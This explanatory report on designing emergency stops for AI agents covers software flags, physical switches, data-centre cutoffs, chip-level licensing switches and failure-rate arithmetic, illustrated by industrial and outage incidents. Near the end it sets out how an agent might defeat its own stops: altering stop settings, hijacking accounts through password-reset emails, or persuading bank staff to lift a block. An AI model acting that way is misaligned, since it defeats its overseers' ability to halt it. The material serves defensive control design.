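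An outside firm may be the first to notice a problem with an agent. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC recommends making it as easy as possible for third parties to identify an agent's activity as the organisation's own. A supplier receiving a hundred orders an hour would then know which organisation to call.

Finally, the company can cut off the agent's access to the model by deleting the key the program uses to call it. The provider will usually start rejecting calls within seconds, although a reply already on its way may still arrive. This is a severe measure because the agent can no longer work out anything, including how to complete a half-finished order, and any other agents that share the key will stop too.

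Cutting off an agent's access to its model provider can still fail to stop its activity. Developers often build in a backup model from another provider, and the program may switch to it automatically during an outage. Scripts that the agent wrote earlier can also run without any model. In both cases, the first provider's usage records show no calls after the stop, but the records of services the agent uses, such as a bank or email provider, still show activity.

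Bengio and colleagues recommend matching the intervention to the severity of the anomaly, so staff do not have to try these mechanisms in order. They describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that runs from limiting the rate of an agent's tool calls to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. An odd invoice calls for the slower rate or the flag. After three payments to an unknown supplier, a single button should revoke the credentials, close the network and end the program together, because taking these steps one at a time would waste time.

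### A red button that took forty minutes

All these times assume that the command reaches every copy of the program quickly. In a large system it may not, as Google found on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report gives an unusually precise timeline of a software stop in use, although the system was not an AI agent.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new check to Service Control, the program that decides whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within the customer's quota. The change came with a "red-button" that could turn the check off. No request triggered the new code until a policy with blank fields entered the database. Copies of the policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly around the world.

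| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The us-central1 region had fully recovered |

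The engineers found the cause in ten minutes but took another thirty to apply a remedy that already existed. The faulty policy had spread almost instantly, while the engineers had to prepare the stop and roll it out. A flag that every copy already reads avoids most of that delay, because staff only have to change a stored value. Google also concluded in its report that a flag on the new code would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

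Recovery took longest in us-central1 because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all depended on. Google had not given them random delays to spread out their requests. A company that stops fifty agents and then sets them all back to "run" at once could overload its own order system in the same way, so it should restart them a few at a time.

Google took an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled the page where it reports outages. If the purchasing company ran its stop page on the agent's server, the clerk would likewise lose the button and the status display when the server stopped responding.

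## Building a physical switch, and how it compares with software

A physical switch interrupts the power or the connection itself, so it still works when the stop page, the server and the network have all failed. Machine builders have the most experience with such switches. They follow ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, whose current edition is *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015). It covers saws, presses and robot arms, but several of its rules make sense for computers too.

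### One press on a machine

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse swings towards a worker, and a colleague hits the emergency stop. The button is red on a yellow background and has no words on it. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide to the standard, explains that people might hesitate over a label they can't read. It also recommends placing the button between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

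The button's electrical contacts touch while the machine runs, letting a small current flow through them. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart through a rigid link, which engineers call positive opening. A spring might be too weak to separate contacts that a surge had welded together, but a hard push can break the weld. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* lists positive opening among the requirements of ISO 13850. The circuit is also fail-safe, because the machine needs the current to keep running, so a broken wire or any other loss of power or signal stops it just as a press does.

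The button latches, so it stays down when the colleague lets go. ISO requires the stop to last until somebody resets it, and no start command may work in the meantime.

The button typically has two contacts, each with its own circuit to a safety relay. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed and a spring opens when the magnet loses its current. The safety relay cuts its output if either circuit opens. If only one opens, a contact or wire must be faulty, so the relay also blocks any restart until somebody repairs the fault.

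The safety relay is too small to carry a motor's current, so it controls two contactors, heavy-duty relays wired in series on the motor's supply line. When the safety relay cuts its output, springs pull both contactors open and the motor loses power. If one has welded shut, the other still breaks the circuit. Each contactor also has an extra contact wired back to the safety relay, which blocks the next start if either contactor has stuck closed. Without this check, nobody would notice the first weld, and a second one would leave the machine with no working emergency stop.

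A motor without power can't hold up a heavy arm, so the joints have brakes. While the machine runs, an electromagnet holds each brake open against a strong spring. Cutting the power releases the spring, which clamps the joint. The electrical part usually takes a fraction of a second. For a category 1 stop, a timer keeps the contactors closed until the motors have slowed the arm.

Before resetting the button, somebody has to inspect the machine and find out why a colleague pressed it. ISO's rules require the reset to be deliberate and the restart to need a separate command. If several people are working inside a machine, IDEC suggests that each put a padlock on the pressed button, so nobody can restart the machine until everyone has left. The purchasing company could do something similar in software by letting the agent restart only after both the clerk and an IT colleague have released it.

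ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the effects. The stop must therefore create no new hazards, and by default it covers the whole machine. A button may cover just one section if stopping everything would be dangerous or would disrupt production needlessly, but it must then be obvious to the person in front of it which section it stops. The circuit must also meet a minimum level of reliability, which on one of the two scales ISO accepts allows up to about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or eleven years of continuous running.

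A button that is easy to press can also be pressed by mistake, so ISO prefers putting it where people are unlikely to bump into it. The standard allows a protective collar around the button only if other measures are impractical, and before the 2015 edition it did not allow one at all, according to IDEC.

### Physical buttons that are software stops

Many machines now use a programmable safety controller instead of a safety relay. The button and its contacts are the same, but a program reads the contacts and switches off the motors, so this is a software stop.

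Such controllers can be very reliable, because their makers restrict what the programs can do and test them thoroughly. But the stop now depends on the program being written correctly. Schneider Electric's ready-made emergency-stop function, for example, does not check for faults between the two contact circuits, so the customer has to add that check elsewhere in the program. Attackers can also change a program remotely, as the makers of the Triton software did with the controllers at the Saudi plant. The February 2026 *Technical Report* from Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, describes a robot whose large red shutdown button worked through ordinary code and so protected only as well as a software stop.

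To tell whether a stop button is purely physical or relies on software, a designer can trace the signal from the button to the power supply and look for any part that runs a program. Radio remotes nearly always contain one. The telepresence robot in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) had both kinds of stop. A wireless button made the arms hold their position and cut power to the wheeled base, so that people could push the robot aside. A second button, on the robot, cut the battery power, shutting down everything, including the sensors and the control computer.

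The wireless button works from across the room, but only while the radio link is up. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that in early tests, a robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived, and its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. ISO allows emergency stops on wireless and detachable controls but requires at least one other stop that is always available on the machine.

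A remote stop can be cheap. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) built a wireless emergency stop from about 83 euros' worth of parts for *Athena*, a rescue robot whose parts cost about 60,000 euros. They also ran a dedicated emergency-stop wire into the base of the robot's arm, separate from the network cable that carries the arm's data.

### One computer

If the purchasing company moved its agent program to a computer in its own office, it could cut the power by hand to stop the agent. Unplugging a desktop computer shuts it down at once, but a laptop keeps running on its battery, perhaps for hours. So does a desktop connected to an uninterruptible power supply, a box of batteries that takes over when the mains fails. The switch therefore has to be between the battery and the computer.

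The computer's power button is not a reliable substitute. A short press usually only sends a request to the operating system, which may have hung.

A power cut also erases whatever is in the computer's memory, including any receipt the agent program has not yet recorded. Some computers are set to restart when mains power returns, which may relaunch the agent. The company should change this setting, because ISO's rule that a reset must not start the machine would forbid the same behaviour on a saw.

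Pulling the network cable is gentler because it leaves the agent program running, with its memory intact for examination, but cuts it off from the bank, the email provider and the model. The stop fails if the computer also has Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. Even if the stop works, the program can still damage local files, and it may retry every failed request when somebody reconnects the cable. The company should therefore end the program before plugging the cable back in.

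### A data centre

Engineers design data centres to keep running through a power cut. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators then start up and replace them. Cutting the power may therefore be harder than Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested. He told USA Today in September 2026 that a kill switch for a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access.

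A fire in Strasbourg on 10 March 2021 showed how much this can hinder people who want the power off. It began in the battery and power equipment rooms of SBG2, a data centre owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official investigation, lists the delay in making the site electrically safe among the reasons the fire spread. Nobody was hurt, but the fire destroyed the building and part of its neighbour, and about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point.

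The local fire service reported that the site had no general electrical cut-off. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that fire crews met electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room. The timeline below combines BEA-RI's findings, including those reported in DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*, with extracts from the fire service's report posted on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators.

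| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | A guard received the fire alarm |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrived |
| 01:20 | The electricity supplier's team arrived and had difficulty cutting the power |
| 01:30 | The supplier cut the supply at the substation, according to BEA-RI |
| 02:14 | SBG2 was entirely ablaze and still had power |
| 03:28 | The supplier disconnected the site, according to the fire service, but the inverters still carried current |
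| 10:02 | The fire was out |

The two reports give times two hours apart for when the supplier cut the power, perhaps because they refer to different steps. In both accounts, electricity remained in the building afterwards. The inverters, which turn battery current into mains current, were there to take over in a power cut. The generators were set to start automatically even during a fire, so OVH had to disable them as well.

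The people in Strasbourg were trying to cut the power, not stop a program, and the fire made that harder than it would be on an ordinary day. But everyone involved wanted the power off quickly, and no AI system was working against them.

A data centre's cut-off switch should be just before the servers, downstream of the point where the grid, batteries and generators join, so that it cuts off all three. A switch at the substation would cut off only the grid. Servers often have two power supplies on separate lines, so the switch has to open both lines.

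Cutting off a whole building also affects everyone who uses it. ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire* reported that OVH had to switch off all its servers at the site, including those in two data centres the fire had not reached. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) acknowledged that a power cut directly affects thousands of customers. It was working on remote cut-offs for separate zones so that a cut would affect fewer customers. It had also rewritten its electrical documentation to help the fire services.

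Vermeer thinks these consequences might keep a company from ever using its switch. Shutting down a data centre to stop one agent also stops all the other work there, which exposes the company to legal claims and angry customers. He argues that using the switch may not even be rational if the company faces no liability for leaving it alone. ISO tries to spare the person at an emergency stop this kind of deliberation. Smaller zones would help, particularly if an AI developer kept its riskiest tests in a zone that no customers use.

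The purchasing company does not have that option. Its agent runs in the same building, and probably on the same physical server, as other customers' programs, and the cloud operator will not cut them all off because one agent is paying the wrong supplier.

### A model at many sites

A widely used model runs in many data centres at once, so there is no single plug to pull. Suppose a provider runs its model at 30 sites, each with a power switch that works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 work is only about 74 per cent:

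0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If even one switch fails, the model may remain available. Large services usually send requests to the remaining sites when others go down, so the model might keep running at the thirtieth site and answer requests more slowly. The provider would also need people at all 30 sites to operate the switches. It could operate them over a network instead, but they would then be software stops. For a model served from this many sites, a central command to stop serving it is the more practical primary stop.

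Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, goes further, arguing in USA Today that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. He says an agent program can be as short as 20 or 30 lines, run on several computers anywhere on the internet and switch to another company's model if it loses the first. He may be right about an agent whose copies nobody can find. But even a hidden agent program needs a model, and the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, so some researchers want to put the switch in the chips.

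### Switches inside processors

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design for such a switch. A stop command can't be relied on to reach a chip that somebody has stolen, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Permission works as follows:

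1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the functions they control do not work.
2. Each block generates a long random number. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign each number. The result is a licence that is valid only for that block and that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
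4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is permanently wired into its circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its function until a new licence arrives.

The authoriser stops the chip by issuing no more licences, but the chip keeps working until its current licence expires. This could take days, because Petrie suggests licences long enough that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. An agent taking two actions a second could take 172,800 in a day. The design is meant to deny chips to people who should not have them, and it would be little use to a clerk who needs to stop payments immediately.

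The large number of blocks is the main defence against tampering. In most computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the functions those blocks control. Cutting into a circuit with a focused ion beam might defeat one block, but doing this thousands of times on each of 10,000 chips would be extremely laborious. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about a billion dollars to spend. A government with the chips in its possession is harder to defend against.

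The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie also proposes mixing several designs on a chip in case one has a hidden flaw. One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share a list of 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 that the block requests. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half the list and would still have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, which would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

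Petrie reports no prototype. The separate parts exist, including a signature-checking circuit small enough for a block, but nobody has shown that thousands of blocks work together on a real AI chip. Designing and making new chips takes years, and replacing the ones already in use would take even longer. In earlier work, Petrie proposed a version that uses the security hardware and built-in software of existing chips. It would be quicker to introduce but could give attackers a single weak point to target.

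Chip makers would also have to cooperate. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer wrote in a blog post that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches, and argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers.

Petrie's thousands of blocks address only part of this objection, because they make a chip hard to unlock but all depend on the authoriser's keys. A thief with the keys could license any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips that depend on them. Petrie would keep backups in several places, require several parties to approve each use of the keys, and give different batches of chips different keys. These measures limit the damage from one theft or one dishonest official, but they make the system more complicated and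 require more people to run it correctly.

Who holds the keys is also a political question. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, on an earlier proposal from university and industry researchers, warned that repressive governments could shut down projects they dislike. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to prevent this as an open problem.

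### Which kind suits which system

The table compares software stops with switches that cut the power or the network connection. It leaves out switches in processors because nobody has built Petrie's design.

| | Software stop | Physical switch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under a second for a flag, but many minutes if staff must roll out a change to a large system | A fraction of a second on a machine, plus the time to reach the switch; hours in a data centre without a proper cut-off |
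| Selectivity | Can stop one agent or block one credential | Stops everything on the same power line or cable |
| Reach | Any place with a working connection | Only the equipment wired to the switch |
| State preserved | Can finish a step and save a list of open work | A power cut loses the contents of memory and may damage files; a network cut preserves both |
| Dependence on working software | Fails if any program between the press and the effect fails | None, provided no battery or generator takes over |
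| Exposure to remote attack | An intruder, or the agent, may be able to disable or trigger it | None over a network |
| Risk of accidental use | A wrong click or faulty script can stop the wrong agent, but restarting is usually quick | A bump can stop everything, and recovery may take hours |

A physical switch is the natural primary stop for a robot or other machine that can injure people. The danger is in one place, somebody is usually nearby, and a brake can hold the machine in a safe position. A software stop is still useful for routine pauses and for robots that are out of reach.

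Software works well as the primary stop for an agent on an office computer, because it can save open orders and leave the company's other programs running. A switch on the power line or network cable is an inexpensive backup that works when the computer stops responding. The purchasing agent runs on a rented server, so software is the only realistic choice. The closest thing to a physical switch is perhaps a telephone call to the bank, which can block the agent's account even if all the company's computers are down.

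AI developers that test agents in their own data centres could also install a switch that disconnects the test area from the outside network. This would stop attacks on other companies' systems while preserving the agents' memory for investigators. The switch has to cut every route out, including any through a shared software store that could relay traffic, and the agents would keep running inside until somebody stopped them. For a model that already serves customers from dozens of sites, disconnecting each site by hand would take too long, so the provider has to rely mainly on software that can reach all the sites at once.

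## Why one stop is not enough, and what a second one adds

Any stop, software or physical, sits unused nearly all the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months, until somebody tests the stop or needs it. Suppose the purchasing company moves its agent to a new server and forgets to update the script behind the stop button. The clerk's page still loads and the button still responds, but the command goes to the old server, where the agent no longer runs.

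### How often a stop fails when somebody needs it

The chance that a stop does not work when someone uses it is its probability of failure on demand. It depends on how often hidden faults arise and how long they stay hidden. Suppose a stop develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one in 50 years on average, and somebody tests it every year and repairs it at once. A fault may arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or six months. The stop is therefore broken for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, and a clerk who presses it at a random moment has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it broken:

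average probability of failure on demand = fault rate × test interval ÷ 2

Monthly tests reduce the figure to about 0.0008, because a fault then stays hidden for only about two weeks.

This is a simplified version of a formula in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, also count repair time. If repairing the stop takes a week and the company keeps the agent running meanwhile, the figure for monthly tests rises from 0.0008 to 0.0012. They treat faults that are detected immediately as a separate group, because those last only as long as the repair. A small program that checks every minute whether the stop page is reachable would move some faults into that group.

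Tests also miss some faults. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training slides from a group of companies that use the standard, works through a plant's protection against excess pressure. The routine test of its valves finds about 85 per cent of dangerous faults, because nobody checks for internal leaks. The whole system would fail about once in 717 demands if the tests found every fault, but with realistic tests of all its parts it fails about once in 295.

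The effect can be much larger when tests are frequent. Suppose the company's monthly test also finds 85 per cent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company rebuilds the stop every five years:

0.02 × (0.85 × 1/24 + 0.15 × 2.5) ≈ 0.008

That is ten times the figure for perfect monthly tests, and hardly better than a perfect test once a year.

The fault rate is the least certain number in the calculation for a software stop. Engineers can look up how often valves stick and contacts wear out, but a script fails because something around it has changed, such as a server's address or a password. A company that changes its systems every week could easily break its stop once a year. With monthly tests, the stop would then have a 4 per cent chance of failing on demand.

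### What a backup adds

If two stops each fail 1 time in 100, independently of each other, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. To match that with a single stop that has the same fault rate, the company would have to test it every three or four days.

Multiplying the two averages slightly understates the chance that both stops are broken if the company tests them on the same day. Each stop is most likely to be broken just before its test, so both are least reliable at the same time. The formula that Lundteigen and Rausand derive for two identical stops puts the average chance that both are broken at (fault rate × test interval)² ÷ 3, or 1.3 in 10,000. Testing the stops six months apart would reduce it to about 0.8 in 10,000.

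A much bigger correction comes from common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables both stops. The beta-factor model in IEC 61508 accounts for them with a single number, β, the share of a stop's failures that also disable the other stop. With β at 5 per cent and each stop failing 1 time in 100:

both fail = (β × 0.01) + ((1 − β) × 0.01)²
= 0.0005 + 0.00009
≈ 0.0006

The pair therefore fails about 6 times in 10,000 instead of 1, and common causes account for five of those six failures. If the common causes also disabled a third stop of the same kind, adding it would lower the figure only to about 5 in 10,000.

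| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both stops fail, per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 6 |
| 12% | 13 |
| 20% | 21 |

The 5 per cent row may be optimistic even for well-understood equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 hidden dangerous failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to a common-cause event, in which failures share a root cause and occur within a limited time. They recommended a β of 12 per cent for these valves, up from 5 in the industry's handbook, and 20 per cent for fire dampers.

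Some of the installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had a great many, so an average may be a poor guide to any one site. The purchasing company has no such records, so any β it chose for its own stops would be a guess. The model is still useful for deciding where to put the effort. In the 61508 Association's example, the two shutoff valves account for about 80 per cent of the system's chance of failure, and roughly nine tenths of the valves' share comes from the common-cause term. Buying better valves would achieve less than preventing one mistake from disabling both.

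A second stop also adds another way to halt the agent by mistake. If each stop causes one mistaken halt a year, the company gets two. Engineers can reduce the number of mistaken halts by having each stop act only when enough of its sensors detect a problem.

Running extra copies of an agent makes it harder to shut down because every copy has to stop, as with the model served from 30 sites. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software engineers regard any single point of failure as a serious flaw and even plan for someone pulling out a machine's power supply. A second copy of the purchasing agent on another server would roughly double the chance that something keeps running, while an independent backup stop for each copy would divide that chance by 100.

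### Two identical breakers at Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two identical circuit breakers failed together twice in four days. An emergency shutdown, or scram, drops control rods into the reactor core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. At Salem, the electric power that held the rods up ran through the two breakers in series, so the rods would fall if either one opened.

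Two coils could open each breaker. The undervoltage coil released a latch when it lost current, which made it fail-safe. The shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current. *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to reactor operators the day the fault came to light, explains that in some designs the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coils. The operators' manual signal went to both coils.

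On 25 February 1983, while a reactor was starting up at 12 per cent power, the water in one of its steam generators fell too low. The automatic system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and the rods fell. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis, the latches on the undervoltage coils had jammed in both breakers. The manual trip worked because it also used the shunt coils.

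The investigation found that the same thing had happened three days earlier. On 22 February, an operator had pressed the manual trip about three seconds after the automatic signal. The reactor shut down, and nobody noticed that the breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal. The purchasing company could miss a failure in the same way. If the clerk clicks "stop" while a colleague is on the phone to the bank, the payments will end and everyone may assume that the button worked. After every real stop, somebody should check which of the two took effect.

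One breaker had failed at Salem twice before, and the bulletin lists single failures at four other plants. After one of these, in December 1973, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended cleaning and lightly lubricating the mechanism every six months. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the 1983 failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The wear affected both breakers because they had the same design and maintenance.

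In the model the NRC used to analyse the event, one breaker fails to open about 15 times in 10,000. The NRC assumed that once one has failed, the other has a 19 per cent chance of failing as well, so both fail about 3 times in 10,000. That is more than 100 times as often as if the failures were independent, in which case both would fail about 2 times in a million.

A backup protects only against faults in parts it does not share with the primary. Salem's breakers had two kinds of coil. A shunt coil needs current to work, so it is useless in a power cut, which is when an undervoltage coil is most dependable. Neither would have helped if the breakers' main contacts had welded shut, because both coils acted on the same contacts.

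The NRC had Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. It also required every plant to test each way of tripping the reactor separately, because a test that uses both coils at once can succeed even if one is jammed. Salem's owner proposed testing the undervoltage coils every 31 days instead of every 62, according to an NRC memorandum on restarting the reactor. If the fault rate stayed the same, that would halve the coils' average probability of failure on demand.

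### Unlike ways to stop a reactor

In June 1984 the commission adopted a rule for cases in which a foreseeable disturbance occurs and the scram fails. The NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, known as 10 CFR 50.62, requires backup equipment that is "diverse" from the normal trip system and independent of it. What the equipment must do depends on the reactor:

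- Every pressurised-water reactor needs a separate system that starts the emergency supply of water to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine. This limits the damage while the reactor is still running.
- Pressurised-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system that cuts the power to the control rods.
- Boiling-water reactors need a second way to insert the rods and a system that can inject a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons. They must also be able to shut off the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces the reactor's power.

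Salem is a Westinghouse plant, so the rule that followed its failures did not require it to have a second scram system. *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a 2003 NRC review, explains that Westinghouse plants can generally relieve more pressure and so tolerate a failed scram better. The commission therefore required a second stop where the consequences of a failure were worst. A company with several agents could reasonably do the same, giving a backup to the agent that pays invoices before the one that drafts meeting notes.

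The rule requires the systems to be diverse only from the output of the sensors onwards, so both may use the same sensors. If those sensors wrongly show that the steam generators have enough water, neither system will act.

The review found no complete failure of a reactor's trip system since 1984. Such rare failures provide little data for estimating the failure rate, and the NRC's estimates ranged from about 2 to 57 per million demands. Much of the improvement came from reactors needing the stop less often. Automatic shutdowns (scrams) fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997, which alone reduced the expected number of failed scrams by a factor of eight.

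Canada's CANDU reactors go further than the American rule. They have two complete shutdown systems, and either can stop the reactor alone. One drops absorbing rods into the core from above. The other uses pressurised helium to inject a solution of gadolinium, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel. Each has its own sensors and logic. A fault such as a distorted channel that jams the rods, or a blocked nozzle in the injection system, affects only one of the two. The systems could still share a maintenance team or a mistaken assumption about how the reactor behaves, so even this design does not bring β to zero.

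### Separately written programs

Software fails because of mistakes rather than wear, so engineers once hoped to make it reliable by having several teams write their own versions of the same program. The teams would make different mistakes, so the majority would outvote any version that gave a wrong result. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

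Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Researchers ran each version on one million test cases and compared how often versions failed on the same test case with how often they would have if their errors were independent. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, which makes the overlap between their failures more striking.

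A plausible explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so good programmers working independently tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The experiment covered only one problem. It shows that multiplying the two failure rates overstates the benefit of a second version, possibly by a lot, but not that a second version is worthless.

The purchasing company could repeat the mistake on a small scale by asking two employees, who never speak to each other, to each write a script that ends the agent program. Neither employee turns off automatic restart, because the instructions do not mention it. Both scripts pass a quick test, but the agent restarts within a minute whichever one the clerk uses.

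Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. But two scripts from the same model would presumably share even more mistakes than two scripts from different people. The company would gain more from a backup that does a different job. If the primary ends the program and the backup has the bank block the account, a designer who forgets about automatic restart can cause only the primary to fail.

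### What two stops for an agent may share

Stops that do different jobs may still depend on the same things. Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 shows how far a failure can spread through a shared dependency. A command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the network between the company's data centres, and the checking tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which direct browsers and apps to the right machines, were set to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

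Engineers could not get in over the usual network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of the internal tools they needed for repairs also relied on the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The company was trying to restart its services, not stop an agent, but a remote stop would have met the same obstacles. Meanwhile, an agent inside a data centre could have kept working with local files.

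The purchasing company's primary stop is a web page that ends the agent program, and its backup has the bank block the agent's account. The two stops look separate but may share any of the following.

| What both stops may share | How one event could disable both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Staff use the same company login for the stop page and the bank's website, and it goes down | Let named staff block the account by telephone, with a code kept on paper |
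| Network | The office loses its internet connection, and its telephones use the same line | Keep a mobile phone and the bank's number at hand |
| Cloud account | The stop page and a gateway to the bank are both in an account that the operator has locked after a password leak | Put one of them with another operator, or leave it to the bank |
| Code | Both stops look up the agent in the same list, and a faulty update has emptied it | Give the backup its own written record of the account to block |
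| Person on call | Only the clerk can use either stop, and the clerk is on a flight | Authorise a different person for each |
| Warning | Both people wait for an alert from the same monitoring program, which has crashed | Have the bank send its own alert for unusual payments |

Even a fairly reliable shared part can cancel most of the benefit of a second stop. If both stops depend on a login system that is down for nine hours a year, or about 0.1 per cent of the time, they will fail together at least 1 time in 1,000, however reliable they are otherwise. That is ten times the rate of 1 in 10,000 expected from two independent stops.

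The true figure may be worse, because whatever makes the stop necessary can also break it. If the agent sends thousands of requests a minute, it may overload the network that has to carry the stop command. The fire in Strasbourg began in the power equipment that people then needed to switch off. An average over the whole year does not capture this, because people do not press a stop at random moments. For each entry in the table, the company should also ask whether a malfunctioning agent could cause the failure.

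Some items that the two stops share are not worth removing. A second cloud operator brings another bill and another set of passwords, and staff may forget how to use a system they see twice a year. For one purchasing agent, a telephone number, a paper code and a second authorised person would remove most of the shared items at very little cost.

### When something acts against both stops

This arithmetic assumes that faults arise at random, but some are caused deliberately, as in the 2017 Triton malware attack on a Saudi plant. The plant's Triconex safety controllers each had three processors running the same program, so two could outvote a faulty third. This protects well against a random fault in one processor. But the attackers had reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and from there they could send the same malicious code to all three processors.

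A physical key on the controller could have prevented reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Triton came to light when a check found that the processors no longer agreed and triggered a shutdown the attackers had not intended. The redundancy helped only because the attackers had made a mistake.

An AI system that acts against its stops is more like the attackers than a jammed latch. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the purchasing agent will change the settings of every stop it can reach. If it can reach both, they will fail together at least that often. Testing them daily instead of monthly makes little difference, since the agent may act after the last test and before someone presses the button. No one has a reliable way to estimate this probability. It could vary with the model, the task and the tools, and a long record of processing invoices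 harmlessly would be weak evidence of how an agent will act just after reading that the company will shut it down.

Against such an agent, two stops are independent only if access to one gives no access to the other. Two stops from the same manufacturer can meet this condition if the agent can reach neither, and two completely different stops fail it if a single password opens both. The company still needs different kinds of stop to deal with ordinary faults, so a good backup differs in kind from the primary and requires separate access.

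Email is probably the weak point for the purchasing agent. Suppose its mailbox also receives password reset emails for the cloud account, which holds the stop page, and the bank's website, where the block can be lifted. The agent has neither password, but it could use those emails to set new ones and get into both accounts. Both stops would then depend on the same mailbox, even though a diagram would show them as independent. Password resets should therefore go to a mailbox that the agent cannot read, and logging in should require a physical security key that a person has to touch.

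An agent that can email suppliers can also email the bank's staff, and it might persuade them to lift the block by claiming it was a mistake and attaching a convincing invoice. The company can prevent this by arranging in advance for the bank to lift a block only after calling a named person on a number the bank already has on file.

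## Making the backup act when the primary fails

The bank can block the purchasing agent's account even when the stop page is down, but a person or a program has to ask it to, so a backup needs a trigger. Without one, people may not notice that the primary has failed, or they may notice and try to repair it instead of using the backup. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars while its staff looked for a fault in a system that was still trading.

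### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

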